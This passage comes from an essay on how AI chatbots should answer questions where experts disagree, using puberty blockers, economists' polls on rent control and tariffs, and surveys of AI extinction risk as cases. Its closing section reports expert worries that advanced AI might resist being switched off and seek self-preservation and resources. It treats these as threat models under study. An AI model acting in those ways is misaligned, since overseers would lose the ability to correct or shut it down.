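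A simple model shows how this can happen. Let p be the chance that treatment helps a given adolescent, B the benefit if it does and H the harm if it doesn't. Treatment is worthwhile on average if

pB > (1 − p)H

or equivalently if p is greater than H/(B + H). Suppose two panels both put p at 50%. A panel that thinks the benefit is twice as large as the harm needs p to be above 33%, so it recommends treatment. A panel that thinks the harm is twice as large needs p to be above 67% and advises against it. When the evidence can't narrow p down, the advice depends mostly on B and H.

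People who emphasise H point to possible infertility, weaker bones, regret, and poorly measured effects on the brain. Palko argued that studies without a proper comparison group can't justify permanently changing a body and mind that are still developing. Those who emphasise B reply that waiting also has permanent effects, because puberty deepens the voice or grows breasts, and later treatment can only partly undo these changes. Socialstyrelsen accepts a version of this point, noting that blockers could greatly benefit some patients registered male at birth, who would otherwise find it hard to pass as women.

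The harm of withholding treatment is also uncertain. Campaigners have warned that restrictions cause suicides. The psychiatrist Louis Appleby examined NHS figures in 2024 and found five suicides among patients of the English service in the three years before it restricted blockers and seven in the three years after. These figures don't support claims of a large rise, but they are too small to rule out a slight one.

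The panels also differ on how much an adolescent's own choice should count. Some consider it the best guide when evidence is lacking, while others doubt that a 14-year-old can weigh a risk to their fertility at 30.

Sweden gave another reason that matters for the expert-consensus rule. Its board said that the experts taking part agreed less than they had in 2015, and treated this as grounds for caution. (It also cited surveys of people who had stopped or reversed treatment. These show that some people do so, but the Swedish agency said it was impossible to estimate how many.)

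### Criticism of the Cass Review

York rated two of its 103 studies of blockers and hormones as high quality, 58 as moderate and 43 as low. It used the 60 high- and moderate-quality studies, or 58% of the total, when it summarised the results. Critics on social media were therefore wrong to say that Cass had thrown out 98% of the studies, which is the best-known criticism.

A group led by the Yale paediatrician Meredithe McNamara, among the more careful critics, objected that York used a modified scoring scale instead of GRADE and that setting aside the low-quality studies lost useful information. The McMaster reviews used GRADE and came to similar conclusions, which largely answers the first objection.

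Critics also argued that Cass was demanding randomised trials, which would be hard to run because patients would soon notice whether puberty had stopped. But York's scale was designed for studies without randomisation, and most of the 103 studies still scored moderate or low.

The hardest objection to answer is that the Cass Review applied a double standard. It recommended psychological care as the main approach, although the University of York's reviews found the evidence for that weak too. Its defenders say that talking is less likely to do lasting physical harm. That is true, but the defence depends on how one weighs different harms, and someone who sees untreated puberty as a serious harm won't accept it.

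Most of the British medical establishment accepted the review. The Royal College of Psychiatrists' *Detailed response to The Cass Review's Final Report* (2024) welcomed it. The British Medical Association initially criticised it but later adopted a neutral position. NHS England's *Children and young people’s gender services* set out plans for a trial of puberty blockers, which was due to start recruiting in 2025. The encyclopedia article *Cass Review* reports that the trial was later delayed, so the evidence Cass asked for will not be available for years.

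### The McMaster authors' statement

The McMaster reviews began with a contract from the Society for Evidence-Based Gender Medicine (SEGM), an American nonprofit sceptical of these treatments. SEGM gave the university $250,000 between 2021 and 2024, according to the encyclopedia article *Society for Evidence-Based Gender Medicine*.

In August 2025, after protests by students and activists, Guyatt and four colleagues issued a statement about how people were using their work. Queer Science Lab quotes them as saying that it is "unconscionable to forbid clinicians from delivering gender-affirming care", and that patients' autonomy matters most when certainty is low. According to Singal's *The Disaster At McMaster, Part 1*, they also said they would take no more money from SEGM and had donated to a Canadian group that litigates for access to the care.

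Each side accuses the other of applying pressure. Guyatt told Mother Jones that SEGM had "behaved very badly" and hidden its real position. SEGM rejects this and defends the reviews. *Activist-biased medicine?*, an article in Gender Clinic News, a newsletter critical of the treatments, calls the statement an apology made under activist pressure. In *Open Letter to McMaster University*, the campaigner Hughes says Guyatt later admitted that he had not read the statement carefully and would never have called the treatments medically necessary. The journalist Ryan reports that Guyatt withdrew himself and his junior colleagues from one of the five commissioned papers.

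The statement does not retract the ratings, but it says that low certainty is no basis for a ban. This follows from GRADE, in which a certainty rating alone never settles a recommendation. GRADE doesn't favour access either. An agency can accept every rating, respect patients' wishes and still decide to publicly fund the drugs only in research. A chatbot that cites the reviews should report the ratings and say that some of their authors oppose bans.

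### Pressure on all sides

Clinicians who provide the care have a stake in it, because if the treatments turned out to do more harm than good, these clinicians would have harmed their own patients. Some also regard advocacy as part of the job. *Gender-Affirming Care for Transgender and Gender-Diverse Youth in Psychiatric Settings* (Kittleson et al., 2025) urges doctors to campaign for access. Court documents released in 2024 showed that WPATH removed most minimum ages from its 2022 guidelines after objections from the American Academy of Pediatrics and a senior health official's office.

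The American government also had a position before it looked at the evidence. The executive order of January 2025 that asked HHS for a review already called the treatments "mutilation". HHS withheld the authors' names for the first six months, and one author was a co-founder of SEGM. Critics said in The Advocate's *Two medical associations update their recommendations on gender-affirming care for trans youth* that the review ignores favourable studies and promotes conversion therapy, meaning attempts to change a person's identity. The review recommends what it calls exploratory psychotherapy.

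Since then HHS has moved from reviewing to enforcing. Its declaration invokes a regulation under which doctors fall below professional standards if they use a treatment the department has declared unsafe or ineffective. *HHS Demands Answers From Medical Orgs Over Support for Youth Gender-Affirming Care* (Walker, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the department demanded that medical organisations explain their support for the treatments. If a society changes its guidance after that, nobody outside it will know whether it did so because of the evidence or out of fear.

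The plastic surgeons' shift came days after a jury awarded $2 million to a woman who regretted having a mastectomy at 16. A researcher quoted in HealthDay's *Plastic Surgeons Urge Waiting Until Age 19 for Gender Surgery* (2026) saw political pressure and legal risk behind the shift. But the society had announced its doubts in August 2024, before the verdict and before President Trump's return to office.

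In the foreword to the Cass Review, Cass wrote that professionals in youth gender medicine are more afraid to discuss their views openly than those in almost any other area of healthcare. Because of this fear, an outsider can learn little about what they believe from their silence or from a unanimous press release.

### Is the disagreement manufactured?

In November 2026, the *New England Journal of Medicine* published one article supporting the treatments and one opposing them. Vaca (2026) objected in *NEJM, the ‘World’s Most Prestigious Medical Journal,’ Endorses the Existence of a ‘Debate’* that the journal had legitimised a dispute that right-wing groups had spent years manufacturing. Scientists made the same charge of false balance against the BBC.

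The test that worked for tobacco was to set aside research that interested parties had paid for. Applying it here excludes the SEGM-funded reviews and the HHS review but leaves the York and Swedish reviews, both of which found the evidence weak. Political groups didn't create the disagreement, though they have certainly exploited it.

The French and German-language societies published their guidance after York's reviews and still supported treatment in some cases. But supportive guidelines are less independent than their number suggests. The Cass Review reports that early guidelines from WPATH and the Endocrine Society influenced nearly all the later ones York examined, except the Nordic ones.

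Kathleen McDeavitt, who wrote the opposing article in the journal, took part in the HHS review, according to Angelus News' *New England Journal of Medicine publishes article against gender interventions for minors*. Kellan Baker, one of the two authors who wrote in support, had led an earlier evidence review that WPATH helped to fund.

### Breast screening

National bodies also disagree about when women should start having mammograms, and hardly anyone accuses them of bad faith. In 2024, the US Preventive Services Task Force lowered its recommended starting age from 50 to 40. The NHS in England sends its first invitations between 50 and 53. Canada's task force proposed in 2024 not to screen women in their forties routinely but to let those who want a mammogram have one.

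The evidence on breast cancer screening is far better. A British trial randomised about 160,000 women and found that yearly screening through their forties prevented roughly one death from breast cancer for every 1,150 women screened. Around one in five women screened had at least one false alarm, or about 230 women for each death prevented. Some were also treated for cancers that would never have harmed them.

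One panel can recommend screening and another can advise waiting from those numbers without either making a mistake. Better trials of puberty blockers would narrow the range of p and might show that the drugs clearly help or clearly don't. If the answer fell somewhere in between, the panels could go on disagreeing.

A chatbot should answer questions about gender medicine the same way it answers the mammogram question, which it can handle easily. It gives a 42-year-old woman in Leeds the NHS schedule, explains that American doctors start earlier, and tells her what she would gain and risk by paying for a scan.

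### How to answer when expert bodies disagree

The proportional form of the rule fails here because the result depends on which experts are counted, as the courts found, and nobody knows which to count. In a count of medical societies, those in the United States alone would supply a large majority in favour of access. Among the national health authorities in the table, the cautious position is the most common. A poll of gender clinicians would probably give a different result from a poll of paediatricians.

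Following the user's national authority is no better as a guide to the science, because adolescent biology doesn't depend on the country. That authority is the right source for what is legal and available locally.

An assistant can apply the rule separately to the certainty of the evidence and to the question of whether to treat. Reviewers largely agree that the certainty is low, so the assistant can say so in its own voice. On whether to treat, it should give the main positions and the reasons for them, and name the bodies and the dates.

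None of the chatbot tests described earlier covered youth gender medicine. A useful test would repeat the same question, varying whether the user is a worried parent or a hopeful teenager and whether they live in Texas, Stockholm or Paris. The chatbot should describe the evidence the same way each time but give the rules that apply in each place.

If a parent asks whether puberty blockers are a good idea for a 13-year-old with gender dysphoria, a good answer might be:

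> Expert bodies disagree about puberty blockers. They broadly agree that your child should have a careful assessment and psychological support, and that there isn't much good research on the long-term effects of blockers. WPATH and the Endocrine Society support offering them to some adolescents, partly because the changes of puberty are hard to reverse and can be very distressing. Finland and Sweden limit them to selected cases, and England limits them to research, because the benefits are unproven and there are possible risks to bone health and fertility. The US health department thinks the risks are too high. These bodies have read much the same studies but weigh the risks of treating and of waiting differently. The law also varies by place, so if you tell me where you live, I can look up the current rules and what to ask a specialist.

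The answer leaves out how many organisations take each side. It also avoids "life-saving" and "experimental on children", phrases favoured by people on opposite sides, because using either would assume an answer to the disputed part of the question before the parent had heard the reasons. If the parent asks which side is right, the assistant can say that this depends partly on how their child is coping now, how long the distress has lasted and how the family feels about the risks. It should still correct factual errors, including the claims that Cass discarded 98% of the studies and that Sweden has banned all treatment.

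## Economists and policy questions: where facts and values mix

National health bodies gave different advice on puberty blockers after reading much the same studies, because they weighed the harms differently. Economists face the same problem with almost every policy they study, since most policies help some people and harm others. Their opinions are also unusually easy to check, because the University of Chicago has asked leading economists about specific policy claims since 2011 and published each one's answer.

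### How the Chicago panels work

The polls began as the IGM Economic Experts Panel and now belong to the university's Kent A. Clark Center. According to the Clark Center's *US Economic Experts Panel*, it regularly polls more than 80 economists in the United States and Europe. Many of the Americans teach at a few famous universities, such as Harvard, MIT and Chicago. Each panelist reads a statement, picks an answer from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", rates their confidence from 1 to 10 and may add a comment. The center reports the plain count of votes and a version weighted by confidence. The weighted share for an answer is

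(total confidence of those who chose it) / (total confidence of everyone who voted)

Zohran Mamdani, elected mayor of New York in November 2025, had promised to freeze rents in the city's rent-stabilised apartments, where a public board limits yearly increases. In the Clark Center's *Housing in New York*, panelists voted on the claim that a four-year freeze would substantially improve the availability of affordable housing for low- and middle-income households. Of the 41 who voted, 32 (78%) disagreed, 6 were uncertain and 3 agreed. The 32 had an average confidence of 7.0, compared with 3.9 for the other nine, so weighting votes by confidence raises the share who disagreed to about 87% (225/260).

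Weighting answers by confidence helps if the most confident economists know the most, which isn't always so. Gürdal and Torul (2026), in *Silicon Experts*, analysed 885 of the center's statements and found that the most confident panelists matched the panel's most common answer less often than moderately confident ones did. Some were presumably overconfident, though others may have known something the majority didn't.

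The wording of the questions matters too. When David Cutler of Harvard was asked in 2013 whether a higher minimum wage would make it "noticeably harder" for low-skilled workers to find jobs, he replied that the word "noticeably" had made him pause. Since September 2022, the center has used only two words for the size of an effect. "Measurable" means its direction is clear, and "substantial" means it is large enough to matter for the behaviour involved.

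### Rent control, the minimum wage and tariffs

These are confidence-weighted results, rounded to the nearest percent:

| Statement | Agree | Uncertain | Disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rent control has improved the amount and quality of affordable rental housing (2012) | 1% | 4% | 95% |
| A national 5% cap on corporate landlords' rent rises would substantially reduce the supply of apartments (2024) | 72% | 21% | 7% |
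| A four-year freeze in New York would substantially improve the availability of affordable housing | 6% | 8% | 87% |
| A $9 federal minimum wage would make it noticeably harder for low-skilled workers to find jobs (2013) | 40% | 22% | 38% |
| A $9 minimum wage, indexed to inflation, would be desirable (2013) | 62% | 23% | 16% |
| Global supply chains make tariffs substantially costlier than 25 years earlier (2018) | 94% | 6% | 0% |

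The 2012 figures come from PolicyEd and the 2024 ones from the Clark Center's *Rent Controls and One-armed Economists*. NMHC, a landlords' trade body, reports 62% unweighted agreement in 2024.

Fortune (2025) cited the 2012 poll when it wrote that economists "universally, hate rent control". But the panelists voted on a claim about the amount and quality of housing, and someone can support rent control while accepting that it reduces supply. In the Clark Center's *Rent Control*, Pinelopi Goldberg of Yale commented that price controls discourage supply, but that without them "no one outside the top 1% would be left in Manhattan".

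On the minimum wage, the panel was evenly split about the effect on jobs but leaned towards calling the increase desirable. Some panelists evidently thought higher pay was worth some lost jobs. Austan Goolsbee of Chicago wrote in the Clark Center poll that the answer "depends what your social welfare function looks like", meaning how one weighs some people's gains against others' losses. The size of the increase also matters. When the panel considered a $15 minimum, Daron Acemoglu of MIT told the Clark Center that low minimum wages don't significantly reduce employment but that the effect probably grows at higher levels.

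The Clark Center's *Tariffs and the Economy* (2025) describes a conference where economists agreed that the year's new American tariffs would damage the economy but disagreed about how much. One reason for the uncertainty was that official rates averaged about 20% in July, while importers were paying closer to 11%. A chatbot can therefore say firmly that the tariffs would damage the economy, but it should be much more careful about the size of the damage.

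Economists on the panel in autumn 2026 were considering New York's city-owned grocery stores, a proposed fee on work permission for foreign graduates, and Social Security, the US state pension. One of the Social Security statements says that linking initial benefits to prices instead of wages would improve the programme's finances "without undermining its social insurance function". Economists can estimate the savings, but how far benefits can fall behind wages before the programme stops serving that function is partly a question of values. A vote of "disagree" doesn't show whether the economist rejects the claim about finances or the claim about social insurance.

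### How far economists agree, and with whom

In 2013, Roger Gordon and Gordon Dahl examined the panel's early votes. They found broad agreement, especially on questions economists had already studied extensively, and no sign of separate liberal and conservative camps. The result is reassuring, although a panel drawn from a few elite departments is unlikely to include many economists who reject mainstream methods.

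The public's views are much further from the panel's. The same year, Paola Sapienza and Luigi Zingales compared the panel's answers with those of ordinary Americans and found an average gap of 35 percentage points. The gap was widest where economists agreed most. For example, more than nine in ten economists but fewer than a quarter of the public agreed that a carbon tax would cut emissions more cheaply than rules such as fuel-efficiency standards for cars. Telling people what economists thought did little to change their answers. Sapienza and Zingales suggested that people doubt economists' unstated assumptions, such as that the government will spend the tax revenue well. If they are right, a chatbot will do better by explaining these assumptions than by repeating what percentage of economists agree.

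Mohsen Javdani and Ha-Joon Chang tested whether economists judge a claim by its content. They showed more than 2,400 economists in 19 countries the same statements but randomly varied the name attached to each. Replacing a mainstream economist's name with a less mainstream one's lowered agreement by about 7%, or roughly a fifth of a standard deviation. Removing the name lowered it by about 11%, or a third of a standard deviation. Yet 82% of participants said people should judge a statement only by its content.

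It can be reasonable to trust a claim more when a respected economist makes it. Javdani and Chang doubted that this explained their results, because specialists in the topic reacted to the source about as much as everyone else, and economists with different politics reacted quite differently. Effects of this size could change the result of a close vote, like the one on jobs and the minimum wage, but couldn't produce the near-unanimity on rent control.

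### Should the city adopt rent control?

This question has at least three parts, and economists can help with them to different degrees.

In 1994, San Francisco extended rent control to small apartment buildings built before 1980. Rebecca Diamond, Tim McQuade and Franklin Qian compared these buildings with similar ones that were slightly too new to qualify. Landlords of the older buildings reduced the rental housing they offered by 15%, by selling to owner-occupiers or redeveloping. The reduced supply probably raised rents elsewhere in the city.

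Sitting tenants gain. The same study found that tenants in the older buildings were up to 20% more likely to stay at their address. Several panelists who opposed the New York freeze also said existing tenants would benefit.

In an invented example that leaves out landlords, a rent freeze saves 100,000 sitting tenants $1,000 a year each and costs 300,000 other renters $500 a year each. The gains total $100 million and the losses $150 million, so the policy is worthwhile only if a dollar counts at least 1.5 times as much for a sitting tenant as for another renter. Someone could defend that weight by arguing that losing a home of thirty years is worse than paying more for a new one. Economists can calculate the 1.5 threshold, but a poll of economists can't show whether that weight is fair.

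In New York, a nine-member Rent Guidelines Board must balance the interests of tenants and building owners, as Phenomenal World's *After the Rent Freeze* (2026) explains. The board voted for a rent freeze on 25 June 2026, according to Vital City. In *After the Mamdani Rent Freeze*, Gupta warned that if freezes continue every year, a large share of the city's roughly one million rent-stabilised apartments will not be standing, habitable and occupied in 2046. Although Gupta sits on the board, this warning is a forecast, which other economists can dispute with evidence about repair costs and rents.

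In a poll reported by City & State (2025), about three in four New Yorkers wanted a rent freeze. *Why Do People Demand Rent Control* cites a German survey in which 81% of 3,500 people rated rent control at least "rather good". Some of these people probably have the economics wrong. But a tenant in a stabilised apartment who expects to gain from a freeze is right, and the panel wasn't voting on whether such tenants would gain.

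There is some dissent about supply too. *Economists Are Rethinking Rent Control*, from the advocacy group PolicyLink, compares rent control with the minimum wage, which is also harmful in the simplest textbook model. Many economists became less worried about minimum wages after studies in the 1990s found little or no job loss. The comparison is fair, but the evidence on the two policies has differed. In 2012, when Richard Thaler of Chicago was asked about rent control, he joked that the next question would be whether the sun goes round the earth. A year later he departed from the textbook on the minimum wage, writing that a higher one would eliminate few jobs or none.

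If a user asks whether their city should adopt rent control, a good answer might be:

> It depends partly on whom you most want to help. Rent control usually helps people who already live in the covered apartments, because they pay less and are less likely to have to move. It also tends to reduce the number of homes for rent over time, which hurts people who are still looking. Economists broadly agree on this, though the size of the effect depends on details such as whether new buildings are exempt. They can't tell you whether protecting current tenants is worth making it harder for future ones to find a home. If your main aim is more housing, most economists would start by making it easier to build. If it's to keep people in their homes, rent control can do that, and so can housing benefits, which taxpayers would fund.

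### Do values enter the science as well?

Splitting the question assumes that economists can answer the factual parts without making value judgements. In 1953, the philosopher Richard Rudner argued that scientists cannot avoid such judgements. Evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so somebody has to decide how much is enough, and the decision should depend on how bad a mistake would be. He said that people should demand much stronger evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Philosophers call the danger of such mistakes inductive risk.

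The threshold works as it did for the panels weighing puberty blockers. If wrongly calling the drug safe is 99 times as bad as wrongly calling it dangerous, people should call it safe only when they are more than 99% sure.

Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that scientists don't need to accept or reject anything. They can report a probability and let whoever makes the decision judge how bad each possible mistake would be. Rudner had anticipated this and answered that settling on a probability of, say, 80% also means accepting the claim that 80% is the right figure. Gregor Betz argued more recently that scientists can hedge until what they say is beyond reasonable doubt, for instance by giving a wide range.

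In 2000, Heather Douglas extended the argument to earlier stages of research. In studies of whether dioxin causes cancer in rats, pathologists disagreed about which growths on the same slides of liver tissue were malignant. Counting borderline cases as cancer makes dioxin look more dangerous and may lead to needless regulation, while leaving them out may expose people to harm. Such choices are already part of the data by the time anyone reports a probability. Economists make similar choices when they decide which workers to study after a minimum wage increase and how many years to follow them.

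Jeffrey's approach still works fairly well for a chatbot, which can give the size of an effect and the range of estimates instead of calling the effect "substantial". Rudner's argument applies most directly to AI developers, because a fixed cut-off for fringe views, such as 5% of experts, treats mistakes about every subject as equally serious. Douglas shows that values can influence findings, but this doesn't make every finding a matter of taste. Pathologists can label the slides without knowing which rats received dioxin, and other teams can repeat the count with a different rule.

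### When "values" hides a finding

People can also call a question one of values to avoid evidence they dislike. A supporter may say tariffs are about national priorities, which is partly true, but Americans still need to know who pays for them. Studies of the 2018 tariffs found that American importers and their customers bore nearly all the cost. Similarly, a campaigner for rent control may say housing is a right, but a policy that leaves fewer homes to rent makes that right harder for some people to exercise.

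Opponents can do the reverse and present a preference as a finding. Whether "rent control doesn't work" is true, for example, depends on if the goal was to build homes or to prevent evictions. A chatbot can deal with both habits by asking what the speaker predicts will happen. It can check that prediction against the research, and the rest of the claim is probably a value judgment.

In October 2020, during the debate over Covid lockdowns, three professors from Harvard, Oxford and Stanford published the Great Barrington Declaration. It proposed protecting the old and vulnerable while everyone else resumed normal life and built up immunity through infection. Days later, other researchers replied in *The Lancet* with the John Snow Memorandum, which called this approach "a dangerous fallacy unsupported by scientific evidence". Each side collected thousands of scientists' signatures. The lists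 show that both views had qualified supporters, but they can't show what share of experts held either view, because the signatories chose themselves.

Whether a country could shield vulnerable people while the virus spread was a factual question, and the memorandum mostly argued that it couldn't. But epidemiologists could not settle how many months of lost schooling are worth preventing one death. In an email that later became public, Francis Collins, then director of the US National Institutes of Health, described the declaration as the work of "fringe epidemiologists". He may have been right that few epidemiologists shared its forecast, but that would not have made its concern about schools a fringe view.

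### What language models say about economic policy

Gürdal and Torul gave the 885 statements to 15 language models and told each to answer as an expert economist. Gemini 3.0 Flash scored best, choosing the panel's most common answer 64.6% of the time, while Grok 4.1 chose it only 45.2% of the time. The panelists themselves matched their own panel's most common answer 52.4% of the time. Most of the models' misses were only one step away on the five-point scale.

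The models' answers varied less than the economists'. They almost never strongly agreed (0.1%, against 13.1% for the panel), and they chose "uncertain" less often (12.5% against 21.0%). They did worst where economists disagreed. Part of this is unavoidable, since the most common answer to a divided question may have only 40% support, and a model that picks another answer isn't necessarily wrong. The models' confidence is harder to excuse, since they rated it at 7.5 out of 10 on average, compared with 5.8 for the panel.

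Two models also gave the same answer more often than two economists did, 69.4% of the time compared with 39.1%. On the most contested third of questions, the figures were 61.0% and 31.2%. Someone who asks three chatbots about the minimum wage will therefore hear much less disagreement than someone who asks three economists.

In *Revealed Preferences*, Coupé (2024) found that ChatGPT 3.5 gave strong, one-sided opinions on surveys written for economists, while GPT-4o answered more like an average economist. He saw little evidence that widespread use of GPT-4o would narrow the gap between economists and the public.

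These surveys mix predictions with preferences. Chupilkin (2025), in *Left Leaning Models*, isolated the preferences by supplying the predictions. He gave GPT-4o mini a policy with stated effects on seven outcomes, such as growth and unemployment, and asked whether a government should adopt it, on a scale from 0 to 100. Higher unemployment lowered the score by about 16 points, and higher inequality and environmental harm each lowered it by about 14. Higher growth raised it by only 3. Unemployment also had the largest effect on the scores of four other models, which were tested on a stimulus package.

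Chupilkin calls this a left-of-centre pattern, but the numbers depend on the gaps he chose. Growth varied by 1.5 percentage points and the Gini index of inequality by 4, and a larger gap in growth would presumably have moved the scores more. Still, the models clearly applied their own weights to the outcomes, and a user who asks only for a recommendation wouldn't see those weights.

Researchers can also build such weights into a test. *From Delegates to Trustees* (2025) measured how well models' votes on policy proposals matched expert consensus, and listed the safety of genetically modified food alongside "the need to reduce carbon emissions" and "the benefits of free trade". Safety is mostly a factual matter, but the need to cut emissions also depends on how much people today owe to future generations. A model that opposed a trade deal to protect one town's factory could lose marks even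 if it had predicted every effect correctly.

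## AI risk: applying the rule when the experts are divided and have a stake

Nobody can check a forecast of human extinction the way economists can check a forecast about rent control, by watching rents. Many of the people who know most about AI also earn their living by building it or studying its dangers. An assistant asked "Could AI cause human extinction?" has to describe a divided field whose members have a stake in the answer. The company that made the assistant has a stake in it too.

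The usual worry is that developers will build systems far more capable than people that pursue goals nobody intended and resist being switched off. Some experts worry more about people using AI to make biological weapons. Whether any of this could happen is a separate question from how likely it is.

### What AI researchers said in 2023

The best-known figures come from AI Impacts, a research project that has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, 2024) reported the views of 2,778 people who had published in leading AI journals and conferences. About half of them (1,321) estimated the probability that future AI would cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. The median estimate was 5%.

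Headlines that January reported that researchers saw a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity, as Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* recounts. The 5% was the median answer, and most researchers hadn't settled on it. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, gives the mean as 16.2% and the range of the middle 90% of answers as 0% to 70%. Five people who answered 0%, 1%, 5%, 25% and 50% would produce the same median and mean, although only one of them thinks the chance is 5%.

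The answers also depended on the question's wording. AI Impacts gave four versions to different researchers, and its *FAQ* reports a median of 5% for most versions but 10% for one about humans being unable to control advanced AI. The higher figure makes little sense as a probability, because losing control is only one of the ways AI could cause extinction and can't be more likely than all of them combined. Presumably the answers were higher because a specific story is easier to imagine. In TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026), Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which warns against building superintelligent AI, gave the survey's median as "something like a 10% chance". Someone who wanted to sound calmer could cite the same survey for 5%.

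About 15% of the researchers AI Impacts contacted took part in its *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (Grace 2024). One reader objected that researchers who don't worry about AI may not have opened the survey. Korzekwa and the other organisers checked for this kind of bias and found that most groups responded at similar rates. This is some reassurance, but it can't show whether worried and unworried people within each group were equally likely to reply. The organisers also caution that knowing about AI doesn't make someone good at forecasting.

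Earlier surveys gave similar medians. AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (2022) reports 5% for an "extremely bad" long-run outcome in both 2016 and 2022, and *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports 2% from a separate 2019 survey.

### Why 5% doesn't translate into 15 words

Under the proportional form of the expert-consensus rule, a view with 5% support gets 15 words of a 300-word answer. That would be a mistake here, because a median estimate of a 5% chance of extinction doesn't mean that 5% of researchers expect extinction. A researcher who answers 5% thinks that extinction probably won't happen, but that the danger is far too large to ignore, as a 5% chance of a crash would be for airline passengers.

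The shares of researchers above and below a given estimate are more useful. At least half of those who answered the general question put the risk at 5% or more. Between 37.8% and 51.4% put it at 10% or more, depending on the question's wording. Roughly one in twenty answered 70% or higher, and at least as many answered 0%. Even a rule that excluded only views held by fewer than 5% of experts would therefore have to keep both the view that AI will probably destroy humanity and the view that it can't.

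Researchers can also be both hopeful and worried. Grace reports that 68.3% thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones, but 48% of these optimists gave at least a 5% chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction. An answer that sorted researchers into optimists and pessimists would leave out the optimists' worry.

### Experts and superforecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute runs a panel of computer scientists, economists and other specialists alongside a group of superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting events. In May and June 2026, it asked both groups how likely AI was to kill more than a tenth of the world's population within a five-year period. Most people could survive such a catastrophe, so the question is broader than extinction, but it doesn't cover a permanent loss of human control in which few people die.

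The median expert put the chance at 5% by 2100 and the median superforecaster at 2.4%, according to Insider.gr's Greek summary of a Bloomberg article. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) also gives the median expert's estimate for different rates of AI progress, which is 2% if progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid. Two experts who agree on the danger at each rate can therefore give different overall estimates because they expect different rates.

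The gap between specialists and superforecasters was wider in a tournament that the institute held in 2022. The table puts those results next to some others:

| Who answered | What they were estimating | Median |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers (2023) | AI causes extinction or permanent disempowerment, with no deadline | 5% |
| AI specialists in the tournament (2022) | AI causes extinction by 2100 | 3% |
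| Superforecasters in the tournament (2022) | The same | 0.38% |
| Experts on the panel (2026) | AI kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 | 5% |
| Superforecasters on the panel (2026) | The same | 2.4% |
| 59 leaders and thinkers in existential risk and AI safety (2026) | Extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100 | 25% |

Forecasters in the tournament also estimated the probability of AI killing a tenth of humanity. The median was 12% among specialists and 2.1% among superforecasters. By 2026 the experts' median was less than half as high, while the superforecasters' had barely changed. The lower expert median doesn't show that specialists became less worried, because the 2026 panel drew on a wider range of professions.

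Discussion doesn't seem to close the gap easily. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a project that brought together 22 people who disagreed about the risk. The concerned group, all specialists, put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, while the sceptical group, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%.

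### Who are the relevant experts?

Machine-learning researchers know how AI systems work, but many have spent little time on the arguments about extinction. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) emailed 1,090 people who worked on or studied AI, and 111 answered. Respondents tended either to see AI as a tool that people can control and switch off or to expect advanced AI to behave more like an agent that develops a drive to preserve itself.

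Respondents rated statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Safety researchers averaged 1.57, academics 3.27 and people in industry 3.57 for "catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated". The same three groups averaged 1.29, 2.93 and 2.71 for "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly".

In Field's survey, the least worried respondents also knew the least about AI safety research. Of all respondents, 63% had at most heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would all have reasons to preserve themselves and gain resources. Field suggests that better explanations of such concepts would help. But people who already worry about AI are more likely to read about its dangers, so the survey can't show that learning the arguments makes people worry. Only about ten respondents were safety researchers, most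 of them from one fellowship programme in Cambridge. These researchers knew slightly less than the other respondents about ordinary machine learning.

The procedure from the courts raises a problem for both groups, because a poll of either would partly reflect who joined it. Few people would choose a career in AI safety if they thought AI was harmless, and few would build AI if they were sure it would kill everyone.

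Superforecasters have the track record that Goldman thought might be the best evidence of expertise, but they earned it on questions that were resolved within a few years. They have also been wrong about AI. In the 2022 tournament, the median superforecaster gave a 2.3% chance that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, compared with 8.6% for the specialists. AI systems did it in July 2025. The institute checked the tournament's short-term forecasts that year and found no clear link between participants' accuracy and how much long-term risk they saw.

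Economists can estimate how much it is worth paying to reduce a given risk, but they have no better way of estimating the risk itself. *The Economics of p(doom)*, a 2025 paper on AI and growth, lists estimates from 0% (Yann LeCun) to almost 100% (Eliezer Yudkowsky and Roman Yampolskiy) and declines to predict which is right.

Some experts refuse to give any number, so a survey that accepts only percentages leaves their view out. The Swedish newspaper *Svenska Dagbladet* asked 50 Nordic researchers and other experts about the risk before 2050. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* reports that three mathematics professors put it at 60–80%, others called it low, and a third group thought nobody knew enough to estimate it.

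### Who gains from which answer?

In 2023, hundreds of researchers and executives signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Extinction Risk*, which says in one sentence that reducing this risk should be a global priority, like preventing pandemics and nuclear war. NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* lists Sam Altman of OpenAI, Daniela Amodei of Anthropic and Lila Ibrahim of Google DeepMind among the signatories. The statement gives no probability, so someone who put the risk at 1% and someone who put it at 50% could both sign it.

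Warnings from inside the companies became more specific in September 2026. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, saying the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. His colleague Evan Hubinger put the chance of extinction within ten years above 10%, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quotes the safety researcher Paul Christiano, who sees a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". Days later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development.

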